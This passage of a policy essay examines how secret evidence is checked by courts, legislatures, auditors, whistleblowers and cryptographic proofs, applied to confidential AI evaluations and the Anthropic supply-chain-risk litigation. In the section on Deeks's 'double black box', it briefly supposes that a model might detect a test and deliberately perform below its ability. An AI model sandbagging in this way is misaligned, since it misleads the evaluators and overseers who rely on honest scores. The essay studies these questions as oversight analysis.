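They seldom asked for permission to speak to the excluded party, partly because a request would show the government how they planned to argue. In practice they could not call their own expert witnesses. The government often disclosed material too late for them to use it properly, and judges tended to defer to officials who said disclosure would cause harm.

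Ministers replied that some claims could not otherwise go to trial. In 2010 the government had paid to settle claims by former Guantánamo detainees, saying it could not defend itself without revealing secrets. Ministers also pointed out that the judge sees everything in a closed hearing, that special advocates sometimes win, and that the rules let special advocates apply for permission to communicate. Parliament passed the Justice and Security Act in 2013.

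The government is right that a hearing with a special advocate is better than no hearing. But once closed hearings are available, officials may ask for one when an open hearing would do. The Supreme Court held its first closed session in Bank Mellat's case, at the Treasury's request. The judges concluded afterwards that the secret material had made no difference.

The Act required an independent review of its first five years. Sir Duncan Ouseley, the retired judge who had reviewed AF's order in 2007, published his report in 2022. He found that the procedure was broadly working as Parliament had intended, but that special advocates needed more support, including better access to earlier closed judgments. Without that access, an advocate may not know that another judge has already rejected the government's argument. Even with more support, an advocate who cannot ask AF about a meeting has to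 guess, so the advocates' central objection would remain.

### Hearings with no opponent

In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may secretly monitor people it suspects of acting for foreign powers. The court ordinarily hears only from the government, so nobody argues the other side. Because targets hardly ever learn of the surveillance, the judges rely on officials to volunteer facts that weaken their own case. The FBI must also keep a file with a supporting document for every fact in an application.

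Between October 2016 and June 2017, the FBI asked a court four times for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency and had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russians. An FBI lawyer altered an email about this before the last application and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. Page could easily have corrected the omission himself if he had seen the applications.

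A politically charged case might not be typical, so the inspector general also examined a sample of 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or inadequately supported facts, with an average of about 20 per application.

The department later told the court it had found 209 errors in the 29 applications, only four of which it considered material. This suggests that the typical application was much better than Page's. But comparing an application with its supporting file mostly reveals mistakes in what the FBI wrote, not what it left out, and omissions were a large part of the problem in Page's case.

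In 2015, before the Page applications, Congress told the court to keep a list of at least five outside advisers. A judge must appoint one if an application raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. In 2020 the court appointed David Kris, a former Justice Department official, as an adviser to assess the FBI's plans for improving its applications, and he told the judges that the plans were insufficient.

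But an adviser has no client and cannot appeal, and the judge decides which documents are relevant enough for the adviser to see. Nobody advised the court on Page's applications, which relied on doubtful facts rather than a new legal theory. Under the same trigger, the court would probably not appoint an adviser in the 40-task case, because the law there is clear and the dispute is about the marking. An adviser for urgent AI decisions would be more useful if the court had to appoint one whenever the outcome depended on secret test results.

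### When the challenger needs an expert

Special advocates are lawyers, and a lawyer who is good at challenging a witness's story may not understand a set of marking notes. An expert with security clearance could help the challenger, but an American dispute over nuclear fuel shows why clearance may not be enough.

Duke Energy wanted to test four fuel assemblies containing plutonium at its Catawba power station in South Carolina. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, a campaign group, argued that the plans for guarding the plutonium were inadequate. Its expert was Edwin Lyman, a physicist with a security clearance. Duke and the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission disputed his expertise in security, but the panel of judges hearing the case accepted it.

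Lyman still needed to show a "need to know" for each sensitive document. The commission's staff, who opposed his side in the case, made the initial decision. The panel gave him access to some documents the staff wanted to withhold, but in 2004 the commission overruled the panel, holding that he could see only documents indispensable to the group's case.

A sensible reason for a strict test is that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and Lyman had already seen other sensitive papers. But it is hard to prove that a document is indispensable without reading it. The case went to a closed hearing without the disputed papers, and Duke loaded the fuel in 2005.

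San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group in California, objected to a storage facility for spent nuclear fuel at Diablo Canyon. In 2006 a federal appeals court told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the facility. The commission's staff found in a new assessment that a plausible attack would expose the nearest resident to only a small dose of radiation, but they kept the attack scenarios secret from the group.

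The group's expert suspected that the staff had overlooked attacks that could set the fuel's metal casing on fire, but he could not confirm this without seeing the scenarios. The staff provided a list of the documents they were withholding, known as a Vaughn index. The commission refused the group's request for a closed hearing in which cleared representatives could read the documents. In 2011 the appeals court upheld the refusal because neither the environmental law nor the Atomic Energy Act required such a hearing.

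A critic who thinks the institute's 40 tasks have little to do with real danger faces much the same difficulty as the Mothers for Peace expert. They can describe what a good set of tasks would contain, but they can't check whether the secret set contains it. If a legislature wants cleared experts to settle that point, it has to establish in advance that challengers have a right to a closed hearing. It should also have someone other than the opposing side decide which documents the challengers' experts need.

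### Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk

The most important court case so far about an AI company's supposed danger to national security began as a contract dispute. The US Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, used Anthropic's model Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused.

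On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets his department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not see the government's analysis until after it had sued. In a formal letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March, Hegseth stated that the company's products were a risk and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The government's entire analysis was in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract.

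In the memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The company replied that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version first. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. On 17 March, Michael said in a sworn declaration that such interference was reasonably likely. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. Anthropic could have corrected the mistake before the designation if anyone had shown it the memo.

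Secrecy does not explain why nobody notified Anthropic. The law lets the department limit disclosure, but the government gave the court no evidence that sensitive information had prevented it from doing so, and it filed the whole record on the public docket.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in its favour on 27 August. She held that before labelling a company a security risk, the government must give it notice, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing, unless the government can show a particular need for urgency. She relied partly on *Ralls* and on a ruling nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. She found no particular need for urgency in Anthropic's case. Michael had emailed Anthropic about the contract the day after the formal designation,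 saying "I think we are very close here."

Lin also found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She concluded that even maximum deference to the department's expertise could not justify a decision with no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage.

The second case, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges weighed that harm against interfering with military purchasing during a war.

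On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Hegseth had formally found that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that urgency excused the lack of an earlier hearing, noting that the Iran war began within days of the dispute, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court found it enough that the department had promptly told Anthropic of its exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let the company contest the decision afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

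A war is a good reason to act before hearing the other side, but that urgency is hard to reconcile with the department giving itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. It could have halted new uses immediately and still spent a few days hearing the company's answer before imposing the wider exclusion. Anthropic was able to reply later, but its answers did not change Hegseth's findings. That opportunity was worth less than an earlier one would have been, because the company was asking the department to reverse a decision he had publicly called final.

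By the time of the ruling, the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after installation. It still won, because the majority accepted that the company could influence Claude through training and updates. The law covers attempts to "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that manipulation need not involve malice. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product.

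The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, but that does not explain why only one court saw an emergency in the same events. The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force, while a permanent injunction blocks the one Lin rejected, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

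Neither ruling shows how an American court would handle a dispute over secret test results. The memo was public by the time the judges ruled, and it contained no test score. If the government had relied on a classified evaluation of Claude, Anthropic might not have learned enough to point out any mistakes in it, and it would have had no right to a special advocate.

The public is not a party to cases like this one. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from many outsiders, including employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges and a supporter of the government. These outsiders could offer arguments to the judges but could not demand documents or appeal. The two parties were also free to settle. If the contract talks had succeeded in early March, before Anthropic sued, Michael's memo might never have become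 public.

There might also be no lawsuit if the minister wrongly released a model. In an American federal court, anyone the model put at risk would have to show a concrete injury of their own before a judge would consider the evidence.

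## Oversight by legislatures, public auditors and whistleblowers

Legislators who disagree with a minister's decision to release an AI model can question her about it without first proving an injury. They can also examine decisions that nobody has challenged in court, and change the law afterwards. When the evidence is secret, a small committee usually does the questioning in private. The public then relies on the committee's members to find problems and get them addressed, even though the members cannot describe those problems publicly.

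A whole chamber can also meet behind closed doors, but this is rare. The US Senate has done it a little over 50 times since 1929, and the House of Representatives six times since 1825.

### The American intelligence committees

The Senate and the House each set up an intelligence committee in the 1970s, after investigations into abuses by the CIA and the FBI. Party leaders in Congress choose the members, who have security-cleared staff and can demand documents. By law, the president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities.

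The president still controls much of what they learn. He can limit notice of an especially sensitive covert action to eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the two senior members of each committee. They normally attend such briefings without staff. After a 2003 briefing on a secret surveillance programme, one of the eight, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy to show later that he had objected.

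Similarly, a senator briefed alone on the 40-task case could ask whether the score of 26 was right, but she could not consult anyone who knew how to grade a half-finished attack.

Members who do understand a problem may be unable to discuss it publicly. Reviewing the book *Secrets and Leaks* for a CIA journal, Manosevitz points out that members briefed on intelligence activities cannot lawfully disclose them or investigate them in public unless something else brings them to light. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in the chamber, but their colleagues can expel them, and agencies would probably tell them less in future.

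In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He could not say that officials were using the act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong, but the public found out only in June, when newspapers published documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden.

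The Senate intelligence committee can vote to publish classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides. The Senate has apparently never used this procedure to overrule a president, and a committee whose majority supports the president has little reason to start it.

### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

Ministers have more control over the British equivalent. The prime minister nominates the nine members of the Intelligence and Security Committee after consulting the leader of the opposition. Parliament can reject a nominee but cannot put forward its own. But the members elect their own chair, and in 2020 they chose Julian Lewis over Chris Grayling, whom Boris Johnson's government was widely reported to want. Both men were Conservatives, and the party promptly expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group.

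Ministers can also withhold evidence from the committee. In 2018 the committee ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the government would not let it question most of the officers it wanted to hear from. The committee's staff have worked for the Cabinet Office, a central government department, and in 2025 the committee complained that this gave officials too much control over its resources.

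The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sends each report to the prime minister before publishing it, and the prime minister can remove anything that would harm the intelligence agencies' work. The committee marks the cuts with asterisks so readers can see where text is missing, but it can do little about delays. Boris Johnson received its report on Russian interference in October 2019, two months before a general election, and the public did not see it until July 2020.

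The AI Security Institute is part of the science department and is not one of the bodies the committee was created to oversee. The committee could ask the intelligence agency GCHQ about any help it gave with the tests. Questions about the scoring would normally go to the House of Commons science committee, which has no routine access to secret evidence. Both committees might therefore miss a scoring error that depended on intelligence.

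### Inspectors general and public auditors

An inspector general is a watchdog inside an American department who reports to both its head and Congress. Unlike a senator at a briefing, an inspector general has investigators who can spend months reading the files. The Justice Department's inspector general found the errors in the Carter Page applications this way. The Commerce Department's inspector general could read the marking notes at the department's AI testing centre and find out whether an official had altered a result.

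Inspectors general can also tell Congress that a secret exists. An intelligence employee with an "urgent concern" can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, told the committees that the complaint existed but did not reveal its contents. The committees could then demand the complaint, and they received it within about three weeks.

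Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. An inspector general whom the president can remove is therefore a weak check on a decision the president cares about.

The Government Accountability Office is harder for a president to control because it works for Congress. It can write a classified report for legislators and a shorter one for the public. It can also run its own tests, as it did on four AI platforms in 2026. Britain's National Audit Office similarly reports to Parliament.

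Auditors are often good at finding secrets that cost a lot of money. British governments spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade to their nuclear missiles, before they told Parliament about it in 1980, and the Commons' Public Accounts Committee later criticised them for it. Testing AI models costs far less, and a spending audit of an institute with a $10 million budget would show very little about whether its judgements were sound. An auditor would learn more by having a second specialist re-mark a random sample of old tests.

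### Colaresi's evidence on later disclosure

Critics of such oversight usually say that it makes a state slower and weaker. The political scientist Colaresi (2012) tested this claim in *A Boom with Review* by comparing how democracies fared in international disputes. His new dataset recorded whether they had freedom-of-information laws that cover national security, legislatures with oversight powers, and a free press.

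Colaresi used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates competitors' strength from their wins and losses against each other. Each country has an ability score, and the probability that country A beats country B is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), where a and b are their scores. If A's score is higher by 0.7, A is about twice as likely to win as to lose. In Colaresi's version, a country's institutions can raise or lower its score.

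Democracies with these institutions were more likely to win than democracies without them, and they inflicted more casualties on their enemies. Their chances of winning were highest when competitive elections were combined with institutions that later revealed classified information. Colaresi's book *Democracy Declassified* (2014) extends the argument to public support and military spending. He argues that leaders can keep a secret during a crisis, but the prospect of later exposure discourages them from abusing secrecy, which gives citizens a reason to support policies they cannot yet examine.

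The results are encouraging but don't prove that oversight caused the victories. Democracies with strong oversight may also have better armies or more useful allies, and a statistical model can correct only for differences that researchers have measured. Leaders who expect scrutiny may also avoid disputes they would lose, which might well be good for the country but would raise their success rate without making them better at fighting. Enemy casualties are an even cruder measure, since a government can inflict many in a war it should never have started.

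A military dispute is also very different from a decision about an AI model. A war usually has a visible result, but if the minister delays a model, nobody may ever learn what it would have done. A testing institute could still use Colaresi's idea by promising to publish its tasks, the models' answers and its marking notes when it retires a test. The people marking the 40 tasks would then know that other specialists would eventually check their work. This would not help a developer whose release date had passed, and the institute would still have to withhold any attack method that remained dangerous.

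### Deeks's double black box

Later disclosure helps only if somebody can understand the files. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national security lawyer, argues that AI makes this harder. Outsiders cannot see into classified decisions, and the officials making them cannot see how an AI system reached its recommendation. She calls this combination a "double black box" in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, an article about her 2025 book.

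Deeks is concerned with governments that use AI for surveillance, targeting or cyber operations. *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from her book, goes through the usual checks on them. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it, so they cannot tell whether the data was obtained unlawfully. Engineers gain influence over policy when they choose which outcomes a system should prioritise. Congress struggles to oversee technically complex programmes even when it gets access to them. Fewer officials understand the system well enough to object, which encourages groupthink and, Deeks argues, makes leaks and rivalry between agencies less effective as checks.

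She also warns of "double unaccountability". Secrecy already makes it hard to find out which office made a mistake, and with AI, the developer, the people who supplied the data or the official who relied on the output might be at fault. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to contractors, which makes the source of a mistake even harder to trace.

Much of this also applies to secret evaluations of AI models. If the 26 solutions include three errors, the institute could blame the contractor that wrote the marking guide, and the minister could blame the institute. Few legislators could settle the matter themselves. Deeks quotes a government commission on AI, which reported that officials at various levels freely admitted to its staff that they did not understand basic AI concepts.

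The model's opacity matters less here, because a specialist can check whether an attack works without knowing how the model produced it. Opacity matters more when a score is low, because the model might have detected the test and deliberately performed below its ability. Leaks and rivalry may also be stronger checks on evaluations than on military operations, because the developer's staff know the model well and do not work for the government, and a British institute may have tested the same model.

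Deeks suggests a law modelled on the covert action statute, under which the president must approve an operation in writing and notify Congress. Failing that, she thinks Congress should require regular reports on how the government uses AI for national security. She also proposes a joint committee on AI with permanent staff. The permanent staff may be the most valuable part of these proposals for overseeing secret evaluations, because a committee can learn little from a notice that a model scored 26 out of 40 without someone to interpret it.

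### What legislators learned about model tests in 2026

Much of what Congress learned about frontier models in 2026 came from the companies that made them. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). Members also watched a demonstration of models with their safeguards removed, which Representative August Pfluger called "very scary". Such a demonstration can persuade legislators that there is a danger, but it does not help them judge whether a particular score justifies a delay.

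On 4 June, two days after President Trump signed his executive order on frontier models, a subcommittee of the same committee held a public hearing. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists witnesses from Google, an industry body, a security company and a digital rights group, but none from the government bodies that would test models under the order. The chair, Andy Ogles, did promise to watch closely how the government's civilian cybersecurity agency carried out its part of the order.

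After the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic later that month, members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider.

In August, Congress began asking why the government's testing centre had stopped publishing its assessments, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Legislators had been able to read the published assessments without a security clearance.

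Senators also have little direct experience of the systems they are asking about. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that Senate offices may use three basic chat services but not agents such as Codex or Claude Code, which can carry out long tasks on a computer. The Senate has good reason to keep such agents away from its confidential files, but it could let staff try them on separate machines that hold no Senate data.

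British MPs can read the results that the AI Security Institute publishes and question ministers about them. In the EU, developers that sign the Code of Practice send their full safety documents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Members of the European Parliament can question the Commission, but the AI Act gives them no right to read those documents and requires officials to protect trade secrets. The Commission must periodically report to Parliament on how the Act is working, but these reports are unlikely to tell members much about any one model.

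Several American bills would produce more information. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish information about their models, report safety incidents and submit to independent verification. The government could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes another bill, from Senator Mark Warner, that would set up a framework for testing models before deployment. Committees could learn a lot from such records, but they would still depend on what officials agreed to show them if the most important results were classified.

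Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican co-author. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs oppose one because it would take work away from them. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee like the one Deeks proposes, then lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the idea.

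More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to investigate AI incidents quickly and brief Congress. As an informal group, the caucus cannot compel testimony, so it will depend on its members' contacts. In early December there was still no consensus on what a final AI law should contain, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

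### Legal protection for whistleblowers

A committee can't ask about a problem it has never heard of. The first people to notice a problem often work for the developer, and they may have signed confidentiality agreements and hold shares they could lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

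Ordinary whistleblower laws often protect only people who report a breach of the law, but releasing a dangerous model may be legal. Sayidali and colleagues point out that an OpenAI employee who had warned the government about the model that later broke into Hugging Face's systems might have had no clear protection.

California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees since January 2026 and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley also tried to pass his own bill in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September. That bill was still pending on 5 November, according to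 The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | Federal bill (pending) | EU AI Office channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks | Current and former employees and independent contractors | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors |
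| What they may report | A danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, or a violation of SB 53 | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, a security weakness, or a violation of federal law | A suspected breach of the AI Act |
| Information covered by a confidentiality contract | Yes, if it goes to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person in the company | Yes, through the channels in the bill. Employees could not sign away their rights | Yes, if the report was necessary to reveal the breach |
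| Classified information | No. A state cannot authorise its disclosure | Protection from an employer would not by itself make disclosure lawful | No. National secrecy laws still apply |

Suppose an engineer at the developer believes the model could solve 32 of the 40 tasks with better tools. To be protected in California, she would need reasonable grounds to think the model posed a catastrophic danger, and a test score may not be enough. The federal standard would be easier to meet. Sayidali and colleagues note that government employees have relied on similar wording for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. The EU would protect her if the developer had broken the AI Act by hiding the model's abilities. But if she worked in San Francisco, it is unclear how she could use a European law to get her job back.

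None of these laws would be much help to a tester at the institute who knew that the correct score was 23, because the tester works for the government and the mistake makes the model look more dangerous than it is. American civil servants have their own whistleblower law, but if the marking notes are classified, they must use an approved channel such as an inspector general. If that channel fails, their only remaining option is to leak the information.

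### Sagar's case for leaks and the replies to it

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political scientist Rahul Sagar argues that leaks are often the only effective check on official secrecy. Judges cannot easily tell how much harm a disclosure would do, and Congress relies on the executive for its information. Leaks can prompt both to act. But the people who leak and publish secrets are neither elected nor appointed by elected officials. They may misjudge the danger or have a motive of their own, and the public usually cannot check the documents they withhold.

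Sagar would keep leaking illegal but thinks officials may be morally justified in breaking the law under five conditions, which Aftergood (2014) lists in *Secrets and Leaks*, a review of Sagar's book. The leak must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety and disclose no more than necessary. The leaker must also come forward by name, unless the wrongdoing is gross. Sagar calls leaks "bitter medicine" because a public that has to rely on them ends up watching a battle of leaks and counterleaks.

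In *Live and Let Leak*, the journalist Shafer (2014) thinks these conditions are too restrictive and that Sagar overestimates the damage leaks do. In 1971 the US government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would gravely harm national security. In 1989 the same lawyer wrote that he had never seen any trace of such a threat. Shafer adds that the press has mostly been careful; the *Guardian*, for example, had published about 1% of the 58,000 files it received from Snowden.

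That record is less reassuring for AI evaluations. A file on the 40-task case might contain a working attack method, and a single careless publisher could release it. A whistleblower could leak most embarrassing facts about an evaluation, such as a wrong score or an altered finding, without revealing the method.

Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy, replies that Sagar gives up on official channels too soon. Between 1996 and 2012, an American appeals panel of executive branch officials completely overturned agencies' classification decisions in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned them in another 41%. These figures show that officials will sometimes overrule other officials when that is their job. It doesn't follow that two-thirds of all secrets are unjustified, because people may have appealed mainly against the weakest decisions.

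The two reviewers also disagree about whether Snowden met Sagar's conditions. Shafer thinks he failed most of them, partly because the surveillance may have been lawful. Aftergood thinks he arguably met most or all of them, because many people considered the programme an abuse whether or not it was legal. Since two careful readers disagree this much, a frightened employee cannot be very confident of applying the conditions correctly.

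The conditions are somewhat clearer in the 40-task case. If the institute had made an honest counting error, nobody would have abused their authority, so Sagar would not justify a leak, even though the developer would lose weeks of sales. If the minister knew that the correct score was 23 and delayed the model anyway, a tester could reveal the score and that the minister knew it, without disclosing any tasks.

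## Cryptographic proofs about evaluations that stay private

The public has to take the word of a tester who leaks a corrected score, a minister who announces that a model solved 26 tasks, or a cleared reviewer or committee member. Cryptography can replace some of this trust. An institute can keep a file secret and publish a short string of characters that lets anyone check a particular fact about it, such as whether somebody has altered it since the test.

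### Sealing a file before the test

A commitment is a cryptographic record that fixes a hidden value so that nobody can later change it unnoticed, much like a sealed envelope left on a public table. The usual method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string.

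Call the institute's file of tasks and marking rules m. The institute picks a long random number r and publishes

c = H(m, r)

where H is the hash function. It keeps m and r to itself. When it later reveals them, anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether the result is c.

The random number r protects values that are easy to guess. A score on 40 tasks has only 41 possible values, so without r an outsider could hash all 41 and see which one matched.

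A commitment is of little use unless somebody can make the institute open it. If the institute refuses, or loses r, the public has only a meaningless string. A law could require the institute to open it for a judge or cleared reviewer on request, and for everyone once it retires the tasks. The judge would then know that the marking notes she receives are the ones the institute had on the day of the test.

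### Proving a fact about hidden data

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls that look identical to him are different colours. Ben hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which.

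The formal version has a public statement x, a secret w called the witness, and a test R. The prover shows that they know a w for which R(x, w) = 1. An honest prover must always be able to convince the checker of a true statement, and a dishonest prover must have almost no chance of convincing the checker of a false one. The checker must learn nothing about w except that it passes the test. In many modern versions, the prover publishes a small file that anyone can check, without exchanging messages with the checker.

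### Calculating with other people's secrets

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute y = f(x₁, …, xₙ) without showing each other their inputs. Suppose three institutes want to publish how often, in total, a second marker changed a score, but none wants to reveal its own count. Each institute splits its count into three random-looking shares whose sum has that count as its last two digits. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

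| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute A (count 5) | 71 | 46 | 88 |
| Institute B (count 2) | 13 | 60 | 29 |
| Institute C (count 8) | 55 | 91 | 62 |
| Sum, last two digits | 39 | 97 | 79 |

The institutes publish the bottom row. Its sum is 215, so the total is 15. No institute has seen another's count, but A and B could work out C's by sharing their own counts and subtracting them from the total.

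A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that encrypts whatever it holds in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a hash of the software it is running, producing a record called an attestation. Users send their data only if the hash matches that of the software they agreed to. Enclaves can run ordinary programs, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of private trading systems, points out that their security depends on the hardware, its built-in software and the attestation process. Users therefore have to trust the manufacturer.

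### What the institute could prove about the 40 tasks

Before testing the model, the institute posts commitments to the tasks, the scoring rule and the threshold on a public list that nobody can edit or backdate. The threshold is already public, but the entry proves when the institute fixed it. After the test, the institute commits to the model's answers and to a mark for each task, 1 if the model solved it and 0 if not.

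For the marks it can use Pedersen commitments, which *Dining Cryptographers are Practical* (2014) employs in a system for anonymous messages. Everyone agrees on two random elements, g and h, of a mathematical group in which it is infeasible to work out an exponent from the result. To commit to a mark s, the institute picks a random r and publishes gˢhʳ. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the marks:

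gˢhʳ × gᵗhᵘ = gˢ⁺ᵗhʳ⁺ᵘ

Anyone can multiply the 40 commitments together to get a commitment to the total. The institute can then reveal that the total is 26, along with the sum of its random numbers, and the public can check the total without learning which tasks the model solved.

The institute could also hide the total and prove only that it is at least 24. Dividing the product by g²⁴ leaves a commitment to the total minus 24. The institute then proves in zero knowledge that this hidden number is a whole number from 0 to 16, without showing which. A total of 23 would give −1, so the proof would fail. The institute must also prove that every mark is 0 or 1, since otherwise it could count one solution as four.

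So far the institute has proved only that it added correctly. To prove that it marked correctly, it would have to show that the committed rule, applied to the committed tasks and answers, gives at least 24 solutions. This is possible if a computer can apply the rule, for example by checking whether an answer contains a password hidden in a practice network. But a person may have to decide whether a half-finished attack counts. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) discusses this difficulty using an AI-written report on an employee's fitness for work, which a physician has to judge, and an AI-designed drug, which needs a laboratory test. If a person wrongly credited three solutions, the institute could still produce a valid proof that its marks add up to 26.

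| Question | Can the public check it? |
|---|---|
| Did the institute change the tasks, rule or threshold after seeing the answers? | Yes, if it posted the commitments first |
| Do the marks add up to at least 24? | Yes |
| Does each mark follow the rule? | Only if a computer can apply the rule |
| Did the institute repeat the test until it got the score it wanted? | Only if it committed to the number of attempts and must log every run |
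| Did it test the model that the developer plans to release? | Not from these proofs |
| Do the tasks measure real danger? | No |

The institute can make human marking somewhat easier to check by having two markers commit to their marks separately before comparing them. It could then prove how often the markers agreed.

### Proving that the same rule applied to everyone

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agency can keep a procedure secret and still use cryptographic proofs to show that it applied the same procedure to everyone and did not design it to disadvantage a particular person. The paper calls this procedural regularity. Tax authorities, for instance, have a reason to hide which entries on a tax return trigger an audit, but they could commit to the list before the returns arrive and prove that they used the same list for everyone.

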